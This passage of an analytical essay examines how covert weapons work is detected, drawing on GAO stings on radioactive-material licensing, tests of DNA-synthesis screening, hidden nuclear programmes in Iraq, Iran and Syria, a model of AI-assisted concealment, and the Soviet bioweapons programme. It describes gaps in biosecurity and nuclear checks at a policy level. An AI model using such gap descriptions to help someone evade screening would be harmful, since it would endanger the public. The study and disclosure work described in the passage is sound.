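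In the next round, the GAO tested the sellers. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators with no genuine licence bought a category 3 quantity from each of two American suppliers. Both shipped it, and the investigators refused delivery. According to the NRC's response, a third order failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent. The GAO's public summary mentions only the two purchases, so someone who read only that page would think every attempt had succeeded. The GAO put some of its findings in a restricted version and, for safety and security reasons, abandoned a related test of customs checks.

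The investigators did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in a single order, because sellers must confirm those licences with the regulator. The NRC treats this as agreement that the stricter controls work. It is reasonable to infer that the GAO expected them to work, but its investigators did not test them.

Changes came more slowly after the later tests. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the agency retrained inspectors after the 2016 report, and working groups reviewed the guidance. By 2022, however, the NRC had carried out none of the report's three recommendations, one of which was to make sellers confirm category 3 licences with the regulator. It had started work on a rule to require this but did not expect to finish it before the end of 2023. It could have issued an immediate order but saw no sufficient basis for one.

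The delay came from a disagreement between the NRC and the GAO about how much a failure of the control would matter. The NRC (2007) likened the radiation from the bomb the GAO had described to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and immediate health effects, while the GAO also counts evacuations and clean-up. The GAO points to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, which involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost 156 million dollars. More tests with fake companies could not settle the disagreement, because the two agencies largely agree that the control can fail.

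The rules also change, which limits how long a test result stays useful. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed revising the agency's security rules for the two most dangerous categories as part of a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

### Orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are a possible choke point in biology. Many compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper the Guardian ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA, harmless by itself, and received it by post at a home address. Suppliers formed a consortium with common screening standards in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. The newspaper's purchase added to the pressure for both, though scientists were already growing more concerned.

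In a later, larger test, reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers with the FBI's authorisation, and 36 filled the order. This is much stronger evidence than one success in three. If the 38 were typical of the industry, between 82% and 99% of suppliers would have filled such an order. But most suppliers had no legal duty to screen, so the test measured a voluntary practice rather than compliance with a law. The orders were also for fragments, not a complete virus.

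In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a computer test of the screening software itself, done without ordering any DNA. The programs missed many altered versions of hazardous proteins. Their developers updated the software before publication, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. A computer test can cover thousands of cases and lead to a fix within months, but it does not test the employee who reviews an order and decides whether to call the customer.

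### Comparing a signature with a choke point

At a choke point p is already high, so a staged application measures s, the chance that the check works. The BACUS team had p = 1 only because it knew where its own plant was. An enforcer looking for a real one would have to choose where to put the sensors. A negative result from BACUS would be quite strong evidence, at least for the sensors available in 2000 and a plant of that size, because sensors that found nothing around the building would hardly do better in a search of the whole country. A positive result would have shown only that the sensors could confirm a tip.

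The remedies differ too. When a licence check fails, the regulator can require a visit or a telephone call, and it can publish the failure because the repair doesn't depend on secrecy. If a small germ plant gives off no trace that distinguishes it from its surroundings, regulation can't create one, so the enforcer has to wait for better sensors or rely on human sources and purchasing records. Signatures do have one advantage, which is that they are properties of the work and should be much the same everywhere. A choke point depends on the official or supplier who handles the case, so a buyer who can choose among dozens of DNA suppliers needs only one to agree.

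A 2006 GAO test involved both methods. According to GAO testimony from that year, investigators carried small radioactive sources through American border crossings to see whether the radiation monitors would respond. The monitors detected the sources' strong signature, but officers let the investigators into the country anyway because the check on their paperwork was weak.

None of these tests measured false alarms. A regulator that turned away every new company would have passed all the licence tests, and a sensor that reacted to every brewery would have found the plant in Nevada. The public accounts of BACUS do not mention the team running a lawful plant for comparison. Without one, even a clear signal would not have shown whether the sensors could tell forbidden work from permitted work.

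Staged tests also can't show how many real violators there are. Suppose regulators catch four fraudulent applicants in a year. If they stop two in three, as in the 2016 tests, then six people tried and two succeeded. But the three attempts in 2016 are consistent with the check stopping anywhere from 9% to 99% of such applicants, so the number who tried could be anywhere from 4 to about 43. In practice, regulators may not even know how many they stopped, since they can turn away a fraudulent applicant without recognising the fraud. Stings and histories of illicit laboratories do cover real offenders, but they have other problems.

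Testing with a fake company makes the whole system look weaker than it is, because it leaves out most of the other ways intelligence agencies might have found a real group. The fake company's founders have no violent associates, no suspicious telephone calls and no disillusioned member who might go to the police. The NRC says it follows intelligence reports and keeps in contact with the FBI and the CIA. It also inspects new licence holders within a year, although a year may be too long if the material is meant for a weapon.

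Other features of the tests bias the result the opposite way or in no clear direction. The 2016 investigators did not try to furnish their premises, and a determined criminal might have tried harder. But the investigators were professionals who knew the rules and would not go to prison if an examiner called the police. The risk of prison would presumably deter some real violators from applying.

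## How secret nuclear programmes were found or missed

Staged tests leave out determined violators, such as governments that have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret. These governments had large budgets and could imprison anyone who talked, yet outsiders usually learned of their production plants before the plants had made enough material for a bomb. Outsiders did much worse at finding laboratory experiments and design work.

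### Why nuclear work leaves traces

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing that material is the hardest step in making the weapon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives this as a major reason inspectors concentrate on the material. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

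Uranium from a mine is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one weapon. Even a perfect plant would have to start with

25 kg / 0.0071 ≈ 3,500 kg

of natural uranium. Real plants leave much of the uranium-235 behind, and the IAEA's corresponding figure for natural uranium is ten tonnes. Baker reports that critics think the agency's thresholds are too high, perhaps by a factor of between two and eight. Dividing by eight still leaves more than a tonne of a metal that few people buy except to make nuclear fuel.

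Uranium's two main isotopes differ in weight by only about 1%, so a plant that separates them by centrifuge needs thousands of machines and a large hall. A plutonium programme needs a reactor, which gives off heat, and a heavily shielded plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. In a study of the intelligence on Iraq, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote that nuclear facilities, unlike chemical and biological ones, tend to be large and expensive, depend on extensive imports and are very hard to pass off as commercial plants.

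Processing the material also releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, pipes and clothing and can stay there for years. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory then picks out single particles and measures their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains around 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 90 million of those are uranium-235. This proportion is almost the same in every mine on Earth, so a particle with a clearly higher proportion came from enriched material.

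This technique, *environmental sampling*, gives a very strong signature, but only if the inspector is in the right room. Baker says an efficient search uses cheap methods to pick out suspect places and keeps expensive, reliable ones for checking them. Swipes are good for checking. The IAEA learns of most suspect places from national intelligence agencies, whose tips Baker considers irreplaceable.

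A swipe sample can mislead inspectors about who enriched the uranium. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA compared them with samples from Pakistan, where the equipment came from, and concluded in 2005 that the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation.

### What exposed the hidden sites

| Case | What the state hid | For how long | What exposed it | What followed |
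|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment plants and weapon design | About nine years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections it could not refuse | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Taiwan | Weapons work at a nuclear research institute | On and off for about two decades, to 1988 | A senior scientist reporting to the CIA | Closure of the main research reactor under US pressure |
| Iran, Natanz | Enrichment plant under construction | About two years, to 2002 | An opposition group | A long IAEA inquiry and, from 2006, UN sanctions |
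| Iran, Fordow | Smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain | At least two years, to 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Inspections and heavier sanctions |
| Syria | Reactor | About six years, to 2007 | Foreign intelligence | An Israeli air strike and, in 2011, an IAEA finding |
| South Korea | Very small laboratory experiments | Between 4 and 22 years, to 2004 | The government's own declaration | Criticism from the IAEA's board but no referral |

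Iraq was the worst failure. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while, as Baker notes, the secret programme operated in adjacent buildings. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* argued that the programme could be discovered only because defeat in the 1991 Gulf War forced Iraq to accept inspections. That summer inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for separating uranium isotopes with magnets, and in September they seized documents on weapon design. They later dismantled every enrichment facility they knew of and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, destroyed the main building at Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to develop and produce the weapon.

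In Taiwan, inspectors already had access to the research reactor, but a reactor can serve either peaceful research or a weapons programme. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that ran the reactor, was in a much better position than an inspector to know which his superiors intended. He reported to the CIA, not the inspectors, during the 1980s and left for the United States in January 1988. The United States used what it knew to make Taiwan close the reactor.

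An opposition group publicly named Iran's Natanz plant in August 2002, and inspectors first visited the following February. American officials said they had watched the Fordow plant for several years before President Obama announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about Fordow a few days earlier, apparently aware that the Americans knew of it. Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it was revealed.

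Syria's reactor was also not yet running when Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. The United States later released photographs taken inside the building. Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new structure, but still found particles of processed uranium. Syria told the IAEA that a large purchase of barite, a dense mineral, was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave a different use, and the Syrian atomic energy agency had stopped the deliveries after the air strike. Baker uses this to show that reporting duties can help even when a state lies, because detailed lies are easier to check.

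South Korea's additional protocol came into force in early 2004 and required it to report more of its research. That August, it declared that some of its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of 10%, and that others had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The enriched sample contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of what the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. The agency had found traces of the plutonium work in samples some years earlier, but the government provided the full account.

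Routine inspection of declared sites did not expose any of the six programmes on its own. In four cases, someone other than the inspectors revealed the location or the intention, and in Iraq it took a war to expose the programme. But production plants take years to build, which gave outsiders time, one of the six conditions for covert enforcement.

### Research is harder to see than production

Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985 and kept that research secret for about 17 years, but it kept the plant at Natanz secret for only about two. South Korea's plutonium experiment stayed hidden for 22 years. Foreign governments had known since 1970 that South Africa was enriching uranium, and satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977. South Africa did not announce that it had built six bombs until 1993, after it had dismantled them.

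The comparison exaggerates the difference because governments watch plants much more closely than laboratories, but the difference also has physical causes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that producing fissile material gives off detectable emissions or needs large, observable infrastructure, while a weapon can be assembled in small laboratories or dispersed buildings. Design work needs even less infrastructure, and much of it is done on a computer.

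The IAEA's inquiry into Iran's past weapons-design work shows how far inspectors can get in investigating such research. From 2005 foreign governments gave the agency documents describing explosives tests, work on a missile warhead and computer models of a nuclear device. Iran said the documents were forgeries. The agency compared them with information from more than ten states and with what its own inspectors had learned, and published its case in 2011. It also asked to see a building at the Parchin military base. It did not obtain samples until September 2015, after Iran had done extensive work at the site, and they did not settle what had happened there.

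In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities had continued afterwards, but that none had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. It also judged that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. The agency's board closed the inquiry that month. Iran has always denied seeking a weapon. The IAEA and Western governments maintain that it had an organised programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.

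Iran's past nuclear work came under scrutiny again in 2018, when Israeli agents took an archive of documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Using the archive and other tips, IAEA inspectors asked to visit undeclared sites and took swipe samples at three of them. Baker reports that all three had particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the sites had belonged to a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

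Particles were still evidence of uranium handling some 16 years after the organised programme ended. The computer modelling left no particles, and the finding about it rests mainly on documents that somebody copied or stole. That finding came at least six years after the latest work it describes. The inquiry is therefore fairly weak evidence that design research can be detected, even with help from several of the world's best intelligence services.

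Nuclear enforcers can tolerate this weakness because a bomb design is harmless without fissile material. Allison and Herzog say that monitoring has long focused on the production of this material, both as a constraint and as a warning sign. This approach doesn't work in a field where the research result is itself the dangerous product.

### Inspection in Iran in late 2026

Even declared material can disappear from view when inspectors lose access. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That contains

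440 × 0.60 = 264 kg

of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's figure for one weapon, though Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%. The board had found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since worked only at the Bushehr power reactor. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both have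 vetoes, voted against the resolution.

In November the United States, France, Germany and Britain said that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of where the material is, kept using seals, cameras and visits. Once the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

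Iran's argument against access is close to the one Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. The Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reported that Iran's ambassador asked whether information from inspections could help guide new strikes, and that he mentioned American rewards for information on Iranian scientists and sites. The fear may well be sincere, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide, and inspectors cannot tell which it is without going in.

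Remote monitoring still gives some information. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Satellites have also recorded vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores its uranium enriched to 60%. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan is in the same tunnels. Satellite images can show the rebuilding of an enrichment hall much more easily than the movement of a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

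### The track record of verification

Baker reviewed how well three kinds of nuclear agreement detected violations. For each kind, the strongest widely adopted system had no known major failure.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow have one of the better records. Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three with extensive inspections. The United States charged, 26 years after the relevant treaty took effect, that Russia had developed and flight-tested a forbidden missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially by national technical means, was adequate. An international network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced. The additional protocols introduced after the Iraq scandal have no known failure either, but Baker calls them nearly untested against secret weapons work.

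Early IAEA safeguards often missed secret nuclear work. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under safeguards, and the safeguards alone did not alert the agency to any of the four programmes. The system also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea, though it did detect a false declaration by North Korea. Baker attributes the weakness to the system's design, because negotiators had focused on declared sites. Later experts suggest that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and believed that governments would never accept more intrusive inspections.

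At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. Baker says that no state has tried to divert a weapon's worth of material from such a site. That claim depends on how one counts Iraq, which in 1990 started a "crash program" to use the fuel from its inspected research reactors in a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment reports that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

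"No known major failure" is limited evidence that a system works, because a good system and a mediocre one may have the same record when at most one state has seriously tried to cheat. Other states may have been deterred, or they may have had no interest in cheating.

The word "known" causes a further problem, *survivorship bias*, which arises when the cases that someone can study differ systematically from those that have dropped out of sight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every secret programme has a 10% chance of exposure each year. A programme that lasts five years then has a 41% chance of exposure and one that lasts twenty years has an 88% chance:

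1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If there were ten of each, historians would know of about four short programmes and nine long ones, and would miss the other seven. From the known cases, they would wrongly conclude that secret programmes are mostly long and that outsiders eventually find nearly all of them. The bias is probably worse for research than for production, because a demolished plant leaves rubble and particles for later inspectors, while an abandoned design study may leave only a few files.

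Baker gives reasons to think that few successful weapons programmes remain hidden. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, although Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. Changes of leadership or policy have also revealed secrets, to varying degrees, in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. These cases help check the bias because the programmes are not known solely through successful detection, and historians can ask what foreign services knew beforehand. But Baker's reasons apply mainly to finished weapons and large programmes. A government that studied a design for two years and gave up has no such reason to disclose the work, and its successors may not know about it.

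### Why governments withhold what they know

An intelligence service that finds a secret plant might not tell the inspectors. The United States gave the IAEA its evidence on Syria in April 2008, about seven months after the air strike, and the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained publicly about the delay.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, attribute such reluctance to the problem already described, that publishing evidence of a violation may expose how a government found it. If a government publishes a photograph taken inside a secret building, for example, the building's owner learns that somebody with access has taken or passed on pictures. The owner can then look for that person, and other governments with similar buildings can become more careful. But if the government withholds its evidence, other states are unlikely to support inspections or sanctions.

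An international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can use secret information without circulating it widely. A government can tip off a few officials at the IAEA, and the agency can then show its board the results of its own swipe samples instead of the secret evidence. Baker suggests that intelligence agencies need inspectors even when they already know about a site, because findings by a single government's secret service carry little weight abroad.

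To test the idea, Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared facilities fell. The second finding is less convincing than the first because the same period brought additional protocols, commercial satellite pictures and the end of the Cold War, any of which might have discouraged secret plants. The data also include only the undeclared facilities that somebody found, so survivorship bias affects this study too.

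Sharing intelligence with the IAEA in secret has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson note that it gives states with good intelligence some quiet influence over the agency, and that it conflicts with the openness expected of international organisations. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the architecture of IAEA safeguards without explaining the changes even to member states. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing creates risks for both intelligence services and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification. The Washington Institute went further and proposed that the IAEA build its own intelligence capability, while expecting some intelligence officials to object that their sources would be less safe.

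Governments may also stay silent when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken the rule being violated, because each exposure raises the known rate of cheating and makes the violator look more threatening to other states. A government that understands this exposes violations selectively. If Carnegie and Carson are right, the public record omits some programmes that intelligence services found, so it understates both how often states cheat and how often detection succeeds. Nobody outside those services can tell which error is larger.

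### A model of concealment against detection

The historical record comes from a period when hiding a nuclear programme was difficult. Allison and Herzog modelled what might happen if technology made it easier. Their model starts with a score of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, to reflect a view that detection is now well ahead of concealment. The scores have no natural unit, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking about policy, not as a forecast.

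Concealment improves smoothly with commercial technology such as 3D printing and AI, until it approaches a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−g × t))

Here t is the time in years and g sets the speed of growth. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. In the baseline D rises by 5 points in year three and by 4 in year seven. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

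d = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

The chance of detection, d, never falls below 10%, on the assumption that luck or a human source always gives detectors some chance. States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected programmes in a decade is that rate times the chance of escape, 1 − d, summed over the ten years.

Allison and Herzog modelled three speeds of growth, named after how far AI progresses. They then added a crash effort to improve detection, with three larger upgrades starting in year one. In another variant, states become up to four times as likely to attempt a secret programme once concealment is far ahead of detection. The crossing years in the table for the two faster scenarios follow from their formula.

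| Scenario | Concealment doubles every | Year concealment overtakes detection | Undetected programmes per decade | With the crash effort | With more states tempted | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

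An expected 0.17 undetected programmes means a 16% chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76% chance. The crash effort works well when concealment improves slowly but makes little difference when it improves fastest, unless more states are tempted. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment improves that quickly, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb.

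The model is simpler than it looks. With a slope of 0.4, detection falls from 98% when detectors are 10 points ahead to 12% when they are 10 points behind, so it works almost like a switch. Nearly all the risk comes from the years after concealment takes the lead. For limited AI this gives

0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − 6.3) ≈ 0.17

which matches the full calculation. The main result therefore depends on the starting scores and growth rates, which decide the crossing year, and there is little evidence for either.

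Some other assumptions look too favourable to the detectors. The starting gap of 30 points implies a detection probability above 99.99%. Allison and Herzog justify the slope with the IAEA's 90% target, but that target is for material missing from declared sites, and the early safeguards repeatedly missed secret plants. Allison and Herzog also check their rate of 0.05 against the programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began earlier, they count two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year. This assumes that outsiders found every programme. If outsiders found only half, the true rate would be twice as high and every risk in the table would roughly double.

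The paper also has a sign reversed in one version of its detection formula, so the chance of detection rises as concealment gets better relative to detection, though the results fit the correct version. Allison and Herzog say that raising the 10% floor to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their own formula, it would cut the risk by about 6%, because the chance of escape can only fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

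A single concealment score also combines weapon design and production, which the historical cases suggest treating separately. AI might help a small team with design, which outsiders could hardly see anyway, but the team would still need tonnes of uranium and a large number of centrifuges. Allison and Herzog allow for physical limits by capping the score at 120, but that cap is still more than twice the starting score for detection. With separate scores, a model could have design becoming harder to detect while the chance of finding the plant stayed high.

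## How secret biological work was found or missed

The IAEA can keep accounts of uranium because it is scarce, but nobody can do the same for the raw material of a biological weapon, which grows. A culture of bacteria that doubles every hour grows almost 17-million-fold in a day, so a few drops from a freezer can matter as much as the whole stock. The germs also don't have to come from a secret source, since Iraq received anthrax strains from scientific collections in France and the United States.

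The equipment is just as ordinary. Weapons plants also have few outward signs, as Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). The small plant of Project BACUS may have been one example, but large plants can be hard to recognize too. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union had ten four-storey fermenters in a building that revealed little from the outside.

Going inside a biological facility is less conclusive than going inside a uranium plant, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work. A team developing a vaccine may grow the same organism as a weapons team and expose animals to it in the same way.

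### The Soviet programme and its cover

The Soviet Union began military research on germs in about 1928. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, to develop new weapons using genetic engineering. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, with another 15,000 at Defence Ministry sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

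Smithson also gives a total of about 65,000, but she counts only some 30,000 Biopreparat staff as part of the weapons programme and adds about 10,000 people who worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Both totals are rough. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official records remain secret and that most of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat employees. Even managers there lacked clearance to know about high-level decisions.

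Most of the workforce officially knew very little. Slides from a University of Maryland (2013) book presentation describe three layers of explanation for what an institute did, from outermost to innermost: civilian work, secret defensive work, and making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for the innermost layer. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments inside every institute.

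Many others guessed what the work was for. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, reports that newcomers noticed the unusual security and the rule against talking to neighbouring laboratories. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, remarked that only someone very naive could fail to understand the work's purpose. Officials outside the programme guessed too. In 1990 a senior Biopreparat official brought the Foreign Ministry a written denial to pass on to the West, and the deputy minister replied that he knew none of it was true.

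### What Western governments believed

In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons, and that political considerations would weigh heavily against first use. President Nixon ended the American programme that year. Davis writes that Western governments then closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire or move on. He calls the result "nuclear blindness", tunnel vision caused by the mistaken belief that only the size of the explosion matters. According to Smithson, British and American officials also assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would do without biological ones.

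Overhead photographs from 1957 showed analysts towers and buildings on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, the programme's open-air test site. In a 1965 intelligence report, analysts declined to classify it as a test site, partly because the test grids looked small and unlike the American ones. In 1986 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still called it only a "candidate". The analysts were looking for a copy of their own country's programme, an easy mistake when a signature is weak.

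By the 1980s American agencies had identified at least seven military sites and correctly suspected that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer new agents. But they had no evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and Doug MacEachin, then the CIA's arms control chief, later said their estimates had little credibility because they went beyond the evidence too often. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet effort was in fact ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

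Soviet leaders also misjudged the United States. Davis says they did not believe it would be so foolish as to give up its weapons. American officials invited Soviet ministers to see the converted sites, but the ministers were dismissive. A country that has stopped forbidden work can't easily prove it when lawful work looks similar. According to the University of Maryland slides, American double agents had also been feeding Moscow false hints that a secret programme continued. The available Politburo documents contain no sign that the hints had any effect.

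### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In early April 1979, maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped through a vent. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the death toll at at least 68. Local officials told doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

No Western sensor raised the alarm, and the first public report came six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. The CIA also had an émigré's account that October but judged the evidence insufficient. Fuller reports followed in early 1980, and American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the defence minister. The agencies had held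 this material for months, but it meant little to them until somebody told them which city and weeks to examine.

In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

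In 1979 and 1980, Soviet officials admitted to few or no deaths from the anthrax outbreak, but in 1986 they gave a detailed account of 79 cases and 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to infected meat. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), an internal intelligence memorandum, explains why analysts still rejected this account. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, which is odd if families were eating the same meat. The whole Soviet Union normally had only about 17 intestinal cases a year.

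Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was not convinced. The intelligence came largely second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", which investigators could not substantiate. Meselson called the meat explanation plausible in 1988, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

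Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that local pathologists had saved autopsy samples. These showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Forgotten studies from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. That explained why people had kept falling ill for so long, which analysts had earlier attributed to a second wave of cases from meat. The team's map, published in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

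The American agencies identified the cause correctly but got many other details wrong. A DIA pamphlet attached to Einsel's memorandum described an explosion, a release of up to 10 kg and reports of hundreds of deaths within days. These errors gave sceptics good reason to doubt the rest of the agencies' account.

The amount of anthrax released mattered legally, because a defensive laboratory may keep a little anthrax but has no use for kilograms. Meselson estimated a release of between a few milligrams and a gram, which could have come from lawful research. Smithson gives about 100 grams, and American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, even though everyone was by then discussing the same accident at a known site. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, provided proof of the violation. In February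 1992, as the new Russian president, he told President Bush that an accident at a weapons site had caused the outbreak.

### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, in Leningrad. In October 1989, while visiting France, he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. No agency had recruited him, so luck played a large part, but British intelligence could then check his identity and question him at length. Because he knew the purpose of the work, he could tell them far more than a satellite could have shown.

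Britain and the United States privately confronted Moscow in May 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied everything. A joint British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet staff had cleaned the buildings and memorised cover stories, but on this and later visits Western experts still saw explosive test chambers and stronger safety containment than the work described to them needed. The visits helped confirm Pasechnik's account, but inspectors without his information would have been much less likely to know which of the country's many biological institutes to visit.

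Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had delivered the false denial to the Foreign Ministry in 1990. He left for the United States in the autumn of 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, so he added detail to what was already known. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could produce, though American visitors to Stepnogorsk later found enormous production capacity there.

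The discovery of the secret Soviet biological programme brought almost no penalty. The British and American governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev, and later Yeltsin, while each was in political trouble. Russian negotiators demanded equal access to American military laboratories and new rules for every visit, and by 1996 the talks had failed. Western experts never got into the Defence Ministry's own sites. Yeltsin ordered the programme closed in 1992, but it had already lost much of its money when the Soviet economy collapsed.

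### Testing the leak model

On Grimes's figures, a secret of this size should not have lasted. Count all 65,000 staff as insiders, from March 1975, when the convention took effect, to Pasechnik's defection 14.6 years later. At the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, about four in a million per year, the chance of a leak is

1 − exp(−65,000 × 0.00000409 × 14.6) ≈ 98%

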